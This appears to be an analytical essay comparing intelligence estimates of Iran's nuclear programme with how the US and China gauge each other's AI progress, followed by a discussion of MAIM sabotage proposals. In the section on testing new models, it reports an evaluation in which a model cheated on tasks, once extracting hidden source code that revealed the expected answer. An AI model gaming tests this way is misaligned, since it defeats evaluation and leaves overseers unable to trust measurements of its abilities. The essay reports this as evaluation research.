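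Gabbard's March testimony does not strictly contradict Israel's claims, because Israel may have obtained newer intelligence afterwards. But on 31 May the IAEA issued a long review of Iran's past conduct. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* (2025) finds clear evidence of violations in that review, but no evidence of a current illicit weapons programme.

Meron called the threat imminent, but a weapon some months away is not an attack about to begin. The argument was largely preventive, and Netanyahu himself spoke of the need to "thwart a danger before it fully materializes". Both men also forecast Iran's conventional strength. Meron said Iran planned to have 10,000 ballistic missiles in three years and 20,000 in six, whereas Netanyahu had spoken of tens of thousands within three. Neither explained whether he meant missiles Iran had ordered or missiles its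 factories could make, a distinction American forecasters had blurred before 1961.

### What the bombs destroyed

President Donald Trump said the strikes of June 2025 had "obliterated" the programme. Within days, a leaked Defense Intelligence Agency report put the delay at only a few months, though officials called it preliminary and low-confidence. Other American officials later estimated a delay of about two years. Israel's prime minister claimed in *Historic Victory Achieved in 12 Days of Operation Rising Lion* (Netanyahu, 2025) to have removed the threat of nuclear annihilation, while Israeli intelligence reportedly thought the programme was damaged but not destroyed. Iranian officials first called the damage superficial and later called it serious.

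In March 2026 Gabbard testified that the strikes had destroyed Iran's enrichment programme and that Iran had made no effort to rebuild it, according to Zeale (2026), a small news outlet.

| Assessment | Judgement | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Trump, June 2025 | Programme obliterated | No published evidence |
| DIA, June 2025 | Delay of a few months | Preliminary intelligence, low confidence |
| Other US officials, 2025 | Delay of about two years | Unpublished intelligence |
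| IAEA, September 2025 | Extensive damage at Natanz; very significant damage expected at Fordow | Satellite images, without visits |
| Gabbard, March 2026 | Enrichment programme destroyed, no rebuilding | Unpublished intelligence |

These officials were not all judging the same thing. The strikes could have wrecked buildings and still caused only a short delay if Iran kept its uranium and a few centrifuges. By the calculation above, a hidden hall with 1,000 of the oldest centrifuges, a twentieth of the number Iran had before the strikes, could finish enriching enough uranium for one bomb in about three weeks. Destroying 95 per cent of the centrifuges would make it much harder for Iran to replace its stockpile or build a large arsenal, but it might hardly delay the material for a first bomb. The IAEA also did not know how many spare centrifuges Iran had, because in February 2021 Iran had ended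 the agency's access to the workshops that made them.

The uranium probably survived the strikes. *IAEA Report* (2026), a Reuters report published by Newsmax, says that the IAEA and Western governments believed most of the uranium enriched to 60 per cent was intact, and that the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored much of it seemed to have escaped destruction. In April 2026 the IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi, still thought most of it was there, according to Israel National News' *IAEA chief* (2026). These are inferences, because nobody from the agency had seen the uranium since the first attack. On 13 June 2025 Iran's foreign minister had written that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials, which may have included moving them.

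The 2026 war caused less visible damage to the enrichment sites than the first strikes had. Satellite images showed damage to the entrance buildings at Natanz and severe damage to a heavy-water plant at Khondab. Netanyahu said that Israel had also killed eight more scientists who were working on the weapon itself. The advocacy site United with Israel reported his claim without supporting evidence.

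### What inspectors could still see

IAEA inspectors normally check highly enriched uranium every month. They combine these checks with Iran's accounts to follow the same material from one visit to the next, and call this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge". The IAEA announced in September 2025 that it had lost this continuity. To restore it, inspectors would have to compare whatever they found with Iranian records covering their whole absence.

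Between the two wars, inspectors visited most of the undamaged facilities but none of the seven bombed ones that had held nuclear material. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026) reports that in February 2026 satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the Isfahan tunnels and activity at Natanz and Fordow. The vehicles could have been removing uranium, clearing rubble or sealing the entrances. From the start of the second war until November, inspectors saw only the power station at Bushehr.

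The first attack also stopped an inspection that might have settled one of the main uncertainties. On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA that it intended to set up a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. The agency planned to inspect it the next day but cancelled when Israel attacked. It still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it has ever operated. In February 2026 Iran wrote that the plant had also been attacked, but inspectors have not been able to verify this.

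On 13 November 2026 Grossi reported that the agency could not rule out diversion of declared material to other uses. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026) reports that the agency could not locate 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and 8,599.6 kilograms enriched to lower levels. The Iranian news site Tabnak (2026), which published a Persian text of Grossi's findings, commented that being unable to verify the stock does not prove diversion. Tabnak has an obvious interest in making this point, but the point is correct, and American analysts gave it too little weight in 2002.

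### How a strike reduces visibility

Inspectors lost access because of Iran's own decisions as well as the bombing. Iran had removed some of the agency's monitoring equipment in 2022, and its government kept inspectors away from the damaged sites after the fighting stopped. But an attack gives a state a strong reason to hide what survives, because inspectors who locate it may also help an attacker strike it. Iran has accused its attackers of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military action.

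In November 2026 the State Department offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme (Scripps News, *US offers millions for information on Iran’s nuclear program despite Trump’s claims*, 2026). Iran replied that the reward might tempt inspectors to spy, and Grossi promised to protect confidential information. The dispute is an example of the trade-off between openness and safety that Coe and Vaynman describe.

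An example with invented figures shows the effect on the next decision. Suppose analysts think there is a 10 per cent chance that Iran is diverting uranium, and inspectors would detect 95 per cent of diversions. If the inspectors find nothing wrong, the chance falls to about half a per cent. After a strike, only satellites remain, and they would detect 30 per cent of diversions. Suppose the attack has also made Iran want a bomb more, so analysts start from a one-in-three chance. If the satellites show nothing, the chance is still 26 per cent, which is just above the 25 per cent threshold for attack in the earlier example based on Debs and Monteiro's model.

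The attacker in this example has gained time, but it has much poorer information for deciding how to use it. Israel's raid on Osirak had similar after-effects. A strike can still be worthwhile if it delays the programme long enough for a government to change or a settlement to take hold, but it is harder to justify if the attacker soon feels compelled to strike again because it does not know how much of the programme is left.

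### A real shift or a misjudged one

The best argument for the strikes of June 2025 starts from Iran's measured stockpile. Iran was the only state without nuclear weapons in the Non-Proliferation Treaty to have produced uranium at 60 per cent. In late 2024 it announced that it would quadruple its monthly output, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*, and on 12 June 2025 it told inspectors that it would install more advanced centrifuges at Fordow. The final enrichment step would have taken only days, so a government that waited for proof of a decision to build a weapon might have had too little time to act. Gabbard had also noted that fighting since 2023 had weakened Iran's defences and allies, so Israel had some reason to expect worse conditions for an attack later.

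However, a growing stock of enriched uranium is evidence of Iran's capability, not of a decision to build a bomb. American intelligence agencies saw no such decision, and as far as anyone can tell, the strikes left the uranium largely intact. Iran's opponents had also helped to create the trend. The IAEA had verified Iran's compliance with the 2015 limits until May 2019, a year after the United States left the agreement, and Iran announced the 2024 increase in retaliation for a resolution against it. Iran may have been accumulating uranium partly as a bargaining chip, although it could still have used it for bombs if bargaining failed.

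The published evidence supports Israel's claim that Iran's nuclear capacity was growing in 2025, but does not substantiate its claim that Iran had begun to build a weapon. Whether the growth alone justified an attack depends on how much weight one gives to the possibility that Iran could have decided quickly and secretly to build one.

The case for the attack of February 2026 is weaker. Trump told congressional leaders on 4 March that without the attack Iran would have had a nuclear weapon within two weeks. TIME (2026) reports that Grossi had said the day before that the IAEA had no evidence that Iran was building a bomb. Gabbard also wrote in a statement that month that Iran had not rebuilt its enrichment capability, but she left out that passage when she read the statement to the Senate. A secret plant might have produced bomb material within weeks, but no agency has reported finding one,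 and a finished weapon would have taken longer.

Netanyahu gave a more plausible reason, that Iran wanted to move nuclear and missile production so deep under a mountain that American B-2 bombers could not reach it. If so, the chance to attack could have been disappearing even if Iran was years from a bomb. But the strikes of 2025 would then probably have encouraged the move.

### Claims that cannot yet be graded

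Nobody can yet judge whether Israel's claim about Iranian weapons work in 2025 was correct, because Israel has not published its intelligence and inspectors have not reached the sites or people concerned. Estimates of the delay to Iran's programme, from a few months to two years, are equally uncertain. They depend on how many centrifuges Iran has left and whether it can reach its uranium. The second war also interrupted any recovery that was under way.

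There is slightly more evidence on rebuilding. The newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) reported that in October 2026 Grossi saw no sign that Iran had tried to repair the bombed facilities. This is useful evidence about known sites but weak evidence about unknown ones. A newsletter, tuzarapost's *President Trump Just Got Handed a Warning from Israel* (2026), relays press reports from November that the head of Israel's foreign intelligence service was urging new joint strikes, while Trump said "We've got time". Without inspections, no one can independently check either man's view of the danger.

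It may never be possible to check the claim that Iran would have had a bomb by now if nobody had attacked. Inspections and archives could one day show what Iran had built and what Khamenei had ordered by June 2025, but not what he would have ordered later.

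## What rivals can see of each other's AI progress

Until June 2025, inspectors could weigh Iran's enriched uranium. AI has no comparable material, and no international inspectors visit the companies that develop it. The United States and China therefore judge each other's progress from indirect signs, such as chip imports and spending, and from tests of the models that companies choose to release. Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. The gap between unreleased models may be wider.

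### Chips and data centres

Developers train AI models on specialised chips, and using more computing power generally produces a more capable model. The US government can track legal exports of these chips fairly well, because the American company Nvidia designs most of the ones that American and Chinese developers prefer. It knows less about smuggled chips. Chinese companies have also rented chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia, which a count of Chinese imports would miss. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, published by Tom's Hardware in late November 2026, reports that the Commerce Department has tightened its rules on such rentals.

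China's own production is harder to estimate. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who ran American export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. A few months earlier, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies had estimated that Huawei held more than two million dies (the pieces of silicon inside finished chips) made by the Taiwanese company TSMC. Huawei's leading chip used two dies, so this stock could in principle have supplied a million chips, five times Kessler's figure. Both estimates could be right, because Kessler's was of a year's production capacity and Allen's was of a stockpile, but anyone who took Kessler's figure for China's whole supply could have badly underestimated it.

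Counting Chinese chips as equal to American ones overstates China's computing power. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, finds that Chinese chips depend on unstable and poorly documented software. It expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for at least the next few years.

Satellites can photograph large data centres, and construction takes long enough to give a rival months of warning. But neither photographs nor power use reveals which chips are inside, or whether they are being used to train a new model or answer customers' questions. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes a scenario in which American officials see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service. Judging a rival's models by the size of its data centres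 repeats the reasoning that produced the bomber gap, when analysts inferred bomber numbers from factory floor space.

Even an exact figure for the compute used to train a model would be only a loose guide to its capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index, produced by Epoch AI, combines the results of many tests into one score. Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025, scores 147.4 and took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released six months later, scores 148.2 and took about one eighty-sixth as many. Epoch calls the figure for Grok speculative, but even if it were ten times too high, the difference would still be large. Better training methods explain part of the difference. Chinese developers may also have gained from distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

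Compute is a better guide to the progress of whole industries. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese rent abroad. Past experience suggests that this should give the Americans a lead of 13 months, about half of which the Chinese recover through distillation. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so if each doubling adds equally to the lead, it adds a little over three months. An analyst who misjudged Chinese compute by a factor of two would then misjudge the expected lead by about three months, which is about half the lead that remains after distillation.

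### Spending, staff and papers

Companies listed on a stock exchange report their spending every quarter, so anyone can follow it with a delay of a few months. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) uses such figures to show that investment by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. Private companies and governments disclose less. Estimates of total spending also depend on what they include. The Korea Times' *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest* (2026) reports a November 2026 estimate by researchers affiliated with the China Finance 40 Forum, a Chinese think tank. China would spend one-eighth as much as the United States that year if only the capital spending of large technology firms is counted, but about a quarter as much ($220 billion against $840 billion) if all spending on AI is included.

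National totals can also hide how spending is divided among companies. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calculates that in 2025 the American company Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese laboratories MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Spending gives early warning because companies pay for chips and buildings before they can use them to train models, but it does not show how well they will use the money.

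Researchers' names appear on papers and professional websites, so outsiders can roughly follow who works where, usually some months late. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, and that a growing number stay there to work. This is a good reason to doubt that a shortage of talent will hold China back, though it is little help in predicting when a particular laboratory will make an advance.

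Published papers offer more detail but appear only after the work is finished, and their authors decide what to leave out. Chinese laboratories often publish technical reports with their models, while the leading American companies now disclose little about how they train theirs. Such openness can end suddenly, as it did in Soviet atomic research in the 1940s. The most useful evidence about DeepSeek, however, was in a public paper, and many of the people who were later surprised seem to have overlooked it.

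### The surprise over DeepSeek

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. It performed about as well as o1, which OpenAI had released in full the month before. DeepSeek had reportedly trained R1 for only $6 million. A week after the release, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in one day. According to a report quoted in AI Frontiers, senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations professed surprise.

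DeepSeek had previewed R1 in November 2024, and in December it had published a paper on V3, the model from which it built R1. The $6 million figure came from that paper. DeepSeek had used 2.788 million hours of chip time, which it valued at $2 an hour, for a total of $5.576 million. It stated in the paper that this covered only V3's official training and left out earlier research and experiments. Some commentators compared the figure with an American company's whole research budget, which was not a like-for-like comparison.

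R1 showed that a Chinese laboratory could match a new American method within months and sell the result cheaply. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an analysis from that January, which found that R1 rivalled o1 at about a thirtieth of the cost. That figure compares prices to users, which depend on profit margins as well as efficiency. By Epoch's estimates, V3 used about a sixth of the training compute of the original GPT-4 and scored higher, at 133 against 126. But GPT-4 was 21 months older, and American methods had also improved in that time.

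The fall in Nvidia's shares made sense only if cheaper models meant companies would need fewer chips, but the large cloud companies went on to buy more. The claim that China had caught up was also wrong. Almost two years later, 80,000 Hours still puts Chinese models about six months behind. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. This is surely an exaggeration, but the paper usefully contrasts R1 with the Chinese models of mid-2026, which can do many of the programming tasks that companies pay Anthropic for.

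American observers therefore underestimated DeepSeek before January 2025, and many then overestimated China. Intelligence agencies had likewise missed the first Soviet bomb and Iraq's early nuclear programme, then overestimated both countries. People who took one rapid advance as evidence that China would soon lead also made the mistake that Levy describes.

### Gaps between released models

Anyone can test a released model within days. Most leading Chinese models have open weights, which means the developer publishes the parameters for others to download and run. The best American models are closed, and outsiders can use them only through the company's own service. The gap between open and closed models therefore roughly indicates the gap between China and the United States, though Chinese companies keep some models closed and American companies release some open ones.

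Epoch AI compares models by country and by openness. Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), also publish estimates. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures only skill at cyberattacks.

| Estimate | Models compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, average since 2023 | Chinese and American, general ability | 7 months (between 4 and 14) |
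| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and leading American models, five subjects | 8 months |
| DeepSeek's own choice of tests, April 2026 | The same | 2 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed, general ability | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open and closed, cyber only | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open and closed, cyber only | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch's May 2026 estimate puts the best open models an average of four months behind the leading model. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open model available and found the last date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. It counted the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of statistical resamplings of the test scores. This rule is generous, and the average gap rises to six months if the open model must actually have the higher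 score. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released in April 2026, scores 151.6, between OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 (150.0) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro of November 2025 (153.5). Its score alone suggests a lag of five to eight months. But its uncertainty range runs from 148 to 159, so under the generous rule it may count as level with more recent models.

CAISI estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each problem, so that the chance of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e^(δ − θ)). It found a much larger gap than DeepSeek did, mainly because it included tests that were not public. On a well-known set of science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI had kept private, they scored 44 and 78. Developers can train their models to do well on public tests, so private tests are probably a better guide to how models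 will do on new problems.

Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, objects that a few of CAISI's tests heavily influence the overall result, and that both CAISI and Epoch use simple setups without the programming tools that developers train their models to use. CAISI committed to its tests in advance, so it did not pick them to make DeepSeek look weak. But testing the models with those tools could still change the ranking in either direction.

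AISI gave the models 70 short cyber tasks and had them attack simulated computer networks. GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June 2026, matched a four-month-old American model on the short tasks. In a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model nearly seven months old. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap seemed to be closing. But two American models had made unusually large advances in April 2026, and AISI warned that it could not predict from its result whether open models would match them. In a joint test later that July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 was still significantly below the most recent leading models.

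Percentages are a worse measure of the gap than months. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) relays a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the performance gap fell from 9 per cent in May 2026 to 6 per cent in June. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, put it at about 3 per cent on 9 October. In late November Tom's Hardware reported scores on another index of 65 for the best American model and 47 for the best Chinese one, a gap of 28 per cent. Chinese models can hardly have fallen so far behind in seven weeks, and this index used different tests and had recently changed its method. On the CAISI figures above, DeepSeek V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by 6 per cent on the science questions and by 44 per cent on PortBench, so someone who can choose the test can report almost any percentage.

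Tom's Hardware also forecasts that the gap may grow to nine months as the United States restricts chip rentals and American companies make distillation harder. Like the German army laws before 1914, these restrictions may change the trend officials are trying to predict.

### Models that companies keep to themselves

Public comparisons use release dates, but a company may finish a model months before releasing it. If American companies hold finished models for four months and Chinese companies for two, a seven-month American lead in releases means a nine-month lead in finished models. ChinaTalk arrives at about the same figure. Its author thinks Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models internal for months while Chinese laboratories tend to hurry theirs out, and adds two months as a personal estimate of the difference.

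A change in release policy can therefore look like a change in relative strength. In the same example, if American companies held each model for another six months to test its safety, the gap between releases would at first shrink from seven months to one. Officials in both countries might conclude that China had almost caught up, even though neither side's research had changed speed. ChinaTalk argues that China would then slow down because its laboratories would have fewer new American models to learn from. Conversely, Zhipu has reportedly postponed releases because it has less access to advanced chips, which would widen the measured gap even before its research fell behind.

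Employees, spies and a few outside testers can see unreleased models. AI Frontiers judged in 2025 that spying was easier for China, because security was lax even at the biggest American laboratories and Chinese firms were harder to infiltrate. If so, Chinese leaders may know more about unreleased American models than American leaders know about Chinese ones. Chinese open releases only partly make up for this, because a laboratory can publish one model while keeping a better one.

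### Testing the newest models

Even testers with a company's cooperation can fail to measure a leading model. METR, an American non-profit, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of software task, measured by how long human experts need, at which the model has a 50% success rate. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated in the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The time-horizon estimate depended on how METR scored such attempts.

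| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | – |

These estimates run from about a day and a half of human work to nearly seven weeks, and the upper limit of 11,400 hours is about five and a half years of full-time work. METR considers none of them robust. Counting every attempt in which a model cheated as a failure may understate its ability, since it might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting these attempts as successes may credit the model with skills it lacks. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

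METR's tasks had also become too easy. By February 2026, models could complete nearly all the tasks in even its enlarged set (METR 2026). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Each evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks, and METR skips some models. In August 2026 its list still had no figure for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released in April.

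METR lacked a reliable measurement, so it used OpenAI's own test scores and the long-term trend to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research tasks. This inference was reasonable, but a method that relies on the trend is least useful for detecting a sudden departure from it, which is what a rival government would most want to know about. OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information, although METR says the company's review did not change the findings.

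METR also concluded that the model would not allow OpenAI to automate AI research completely. But a laboratory whose internal models partly automate its research could still speed up enough to pull ahead before it released anything. The regular measures of how much research AI already does come from the laboratories themselves, which decide what counts as research, keep the records and choose which results to publish. A company may want to report a high figure to impress investors or a low one to avoid alarming regulators, and a rival government has no independent record to check it against.

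## Proposals to sabotage rival AI projects, and the problem of visibility

The best-known proposal for AI deterrence would have governments watch for foreign AI laboratories automating their own research and, if necessary, sabotage that work. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, made it in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with former Google head Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. But a foreign government can hardly check how far a laboratory has automated its research.

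### Why a state would sabotage a rival

Hendrycks and his co-authors define superintelligence as AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain. They expect that a state with sole control of it could develop new weapons much faster than anyone else, and perhaps disable its rivals' nuclear forces. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that an American promise to use such a system only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. This is the same commitment problem, but with a much larger shift in power. States would also fear that the developer might lose control of the system, which would endanger even the developer's allies.

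They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all AI research and design their own successors. Even a short lead could then become decisive. If automated research went ten times as fast, a seven-month lead would equal almost six years of research at the old pace.

Rivals would respond in steps. They might first secretly interfere with a model's training, then launch open cyberattacks, then physically attack data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and Khoja believe states could already do much of this. Advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily, and most laboratories guard their secrets badly.

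To know when to sabotage a rival's project, a state would have to track the rival's chips, data centres and scientists, and tell a dangerous project from a data centre that serves ordinary customers. Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore want governments to discuss their red lines, the acts that would trigger sabotage, and to accept inspections. They also want companies to build data centres far from cities and governments not to fortify them.

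Hendrycks and Khoja call such sabotage pre-emption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The sabotage is closer to preventive war, because a laboratory that has just automated its research may still be months from any usable weapon.

### False alarms and missed warnings

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold, writing in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits, doubts that states could watch each other well enough. Watching chips and data centres would not reveal a new algorithm or a way of learning from less data, either of which could matter as much as hardware. Rivals would also have to watch at least a dozen American laboratories that are developing advanced models, some at several sites. A state with a promising project might spread false reports that it was doing badly, because an unfinished AI project may invite an attack. Finished missiles, by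 contrast, discourage an attack, and Khrushchev exaggerated his missile force.

A state could make both kinds of error at once. Suppose a country has 200 large data centres, and two of them are secretly running automated research. Foreign analysts have a 90 per cent chance of identifying each dangerous site, and a 5 per cent chance of wrongly suspecting each harmless one. On average, they will suspect about twelve sites, about ten of them harmless. Even if their government destroyed every suspected site, it would still have a 19 per cent chance of missing at least one of the two dangerous ones.

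Rapid progress would make this worse. A laboratory might make a breakthrough and use it before foreign analysts could confirm it, and both governments would know this. Arnold fears that each government would then consider attacking first, because it would expect its rival to attack on suspicion alone. The preventive motive would mix with a pre-emptive one, as it did in the last days of July 1914. Spying could add to the tension, because an agent who can measure a laboratory's progress may also be able to steal its work.

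Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but they attribute this danger to the race to build superintelligence, not to MAIM. They argue that frightened states would be more likely to attack by mistake without agreed red lines and gradual steps. They add that, by most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond.

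Proponents of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) are right that rejecting the doctrine would not remove the temptation to attack. But they also expect international norms to become more accepting of sabotage, which would reduce the diplomatic backlash against it. States could then act on weaker suspicion, so the doctrine would itself add some risk.

### Red lines and credible threats

David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours an international halt to the most advanced AI development, considers fully automated research a poor red line. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), he argues that a state which detected it might have very little time left. The line is also blurred, because AI is gradually taking over more of the work, and a laboratory could advance in small steps without ever giving its rivals a clear reason to attack. A model that gets better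 at programming probably gets better at AI research too. Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, so foreign spies are unlikely to do better.

Abecassis also finds the demand for inspections circular. A state is supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage, but it cannot credibly threaten to punish a violation it could detect only through inspections.

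Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague red lines can still deter. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have not said exactly how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. This is weak evidence, since rivals may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone. A national blackout is also obvious, whereas a laboratory can automate its research gradually. Hendrycks and Khoja answer the charge of circularity better, by pointing out that intelligence agencies already spy on foreign laboratories, so a state could begin with what its spies learn and press for inspections later.

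Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in large data centres. Other states could see a violation far more easily, but the rule would also stop a lot of harmless work and delay some of the benefits of AI.

Critics also question whether sabotage would work. Developers monitor training closely and can return to a saved copy of the model if something goes wrong. Abecassis notes that the computer worm Stuxnet probably damaged only 11 per cent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have. In the simulated crises he has seen, which he acknowledges are a limited sample, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but this slowed them without stopping them.

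Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND made similar objections in 2025, and Mazarr later restated them in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argued that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Each would examine the other's AI work with almost paranoid intensity, which could lead to a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, add that threats of retaliation could deter the saboteur. They cite a 2018 American policy document that they read as allowing a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

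Hendrycks and Khoja think critics judge MAIM too much by the standards of nuclear deterrence. They argue that a saboteur does not need to survive a first strike and retaliate, because it acts before the rival's project is complete, and that the threat can work even if the victim never learns who carried it out. But this does not answer the objection that sabotage could escalate, since the victim may retaliate against the wrong country if it cannot identify the saboteur, or start a larger war if it can.

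The RAND researchers' most damaging objection is that a state that ignores the threat loses, at worst, about as much as it would by obeying and giving up its AI project, so a determined government would carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still force such a government to spend money on protection instead of research, and might steer it away from the riskiest methods. If the government fortified its data centres and refused to negotiate, others would have ample evidence of its hostile intentions.

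That last inference is dangerous. Mazarr advises the United States to hide, disperse and fortify parts of its AI infrastructure so that nobody can gain by attacking first. If the government did this purely for defense, it could still appear, by Hendrycks and Khoja's standard, to be preparing to dominate the world. American officials made a similar mistake about Iraq when they took its obstruction of inspectors as a sign of hidden weapons.

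Under Mazarr's alternative, the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and the United States would try to learn as much as possible about China's work while concealing parts of its own. If China did the same, each country would be safer from attack but less able to see what the other was doing. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes greater resilience to discourage conflict over AI.

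### How likely sabotage is

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy puts numbers on the argument for the case in which the United States leads and China considers sabotage. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that its attacks will delay American AI by at least six months. If they do, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is therefore about 25 per cent.

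| Outcome | Chance implied by Delaney's figures |
|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose nearly all its power | 30% |
| China expects this but does not delay American AI by six months | 28% |
| China delays American AI and the United States does not back down | 17% |
| China delays American AI and the United States backs down | 25% |

Delaney describes the 25 per cent as the chance that these dynamics slow AI development by at least six months. By his definitions, that chance is at least 42 per cent, the sum of the last two rows. The 17 per cent row deserves as much attention as the 25 per cent, because it includes the cases where sabotage leads to a wider war. All these numbers are personal judgements. Lowering each of the three estimates by ten percentage points would cut the final result from 25 to 15 per cent.

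He is doubtful partly because China might misjudge the situation in either direction. Many influential people in China are sceptical that current methods will lead to superintelligence, so China might not react until too late. It might also decide that it can keep up by copying or stealing American models, and so see no need to attack. Even with perfect spying, Chinese leaders would learn only what American laboratories had built, and would still have to forecast how an unprecedented technology would change the balance of power.

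### An AI project as a hidden investment

Debs and Monteiro's model of hidden arming applies to part of this problem. A state or company can secretly decide to automate AI research, and a rival may want to strike before the work succeeds. In the model, the watching state attacks when the probability it assigns to hidden arming exceeds the losses from attacking divided by the size of the expected shift in power. The table applies this rule to invented figures, with 100 points at stake and the attack assumed to succeed.

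| | Shift of 10 points | Shift of 40 points | Shift of 90 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret cyberattack, costing 2 points | Attack above 20% suspicion | Above 5% | Above 2% |
| Missile strikes, costing 30 points | Never attack | Above 75% | Above 33% |

Debs and Monteiro assume that both sides know how large the shift in power would be, but nobody knows how much superintelligence would shift it. Hendrycks and Khoja's argument belongs in the right-hand column. Mazarr expects progress to be slow and uneven, with new discoveries taking years to test and turn into products, which suggests the left-hand column. Two advisers who agreed on the evidence of a secret project could therefore still disagree about what to do, with one willing to launch missiles on a one-in-three suspicion and the other never willing to launch them.

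The model also treats arming as a single decision, whereas AI laboratories improve their models continually. Suppose a rival gains 2 points a month, and an attacker would lose 30 points by launching missile strikes. After 20 months the rival will have gained 40 points, enough to justify the strikes if leaders could be sure of stopping it. But they lose only 2 points by waiting another month, so they have good reason to wait as long as they could still strike later. They would be most tempted to attack if they thought they would soon be unable to, for instance because the rival was moving its computers underground. Netanyahu gave a similar reason for attacking Iran in 2026.

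If the rival can quickly repair the damage, large attacks make less sense and small ones may become routine. Suppose the attacker gains 4 points for each month of delay. Missile strikes that lose it 30 points must then delay the project by more than seven and a half months to be worthwhile, while a cyberattack that loses it 2 points needs to cause a delay of only about two weeks. This fits Abecassis's simulations, in which the players sabotaged each other repeatedly without stopping either side's progress. Routine sabotage could still cause a war if one attack did more damage than its planners intended.

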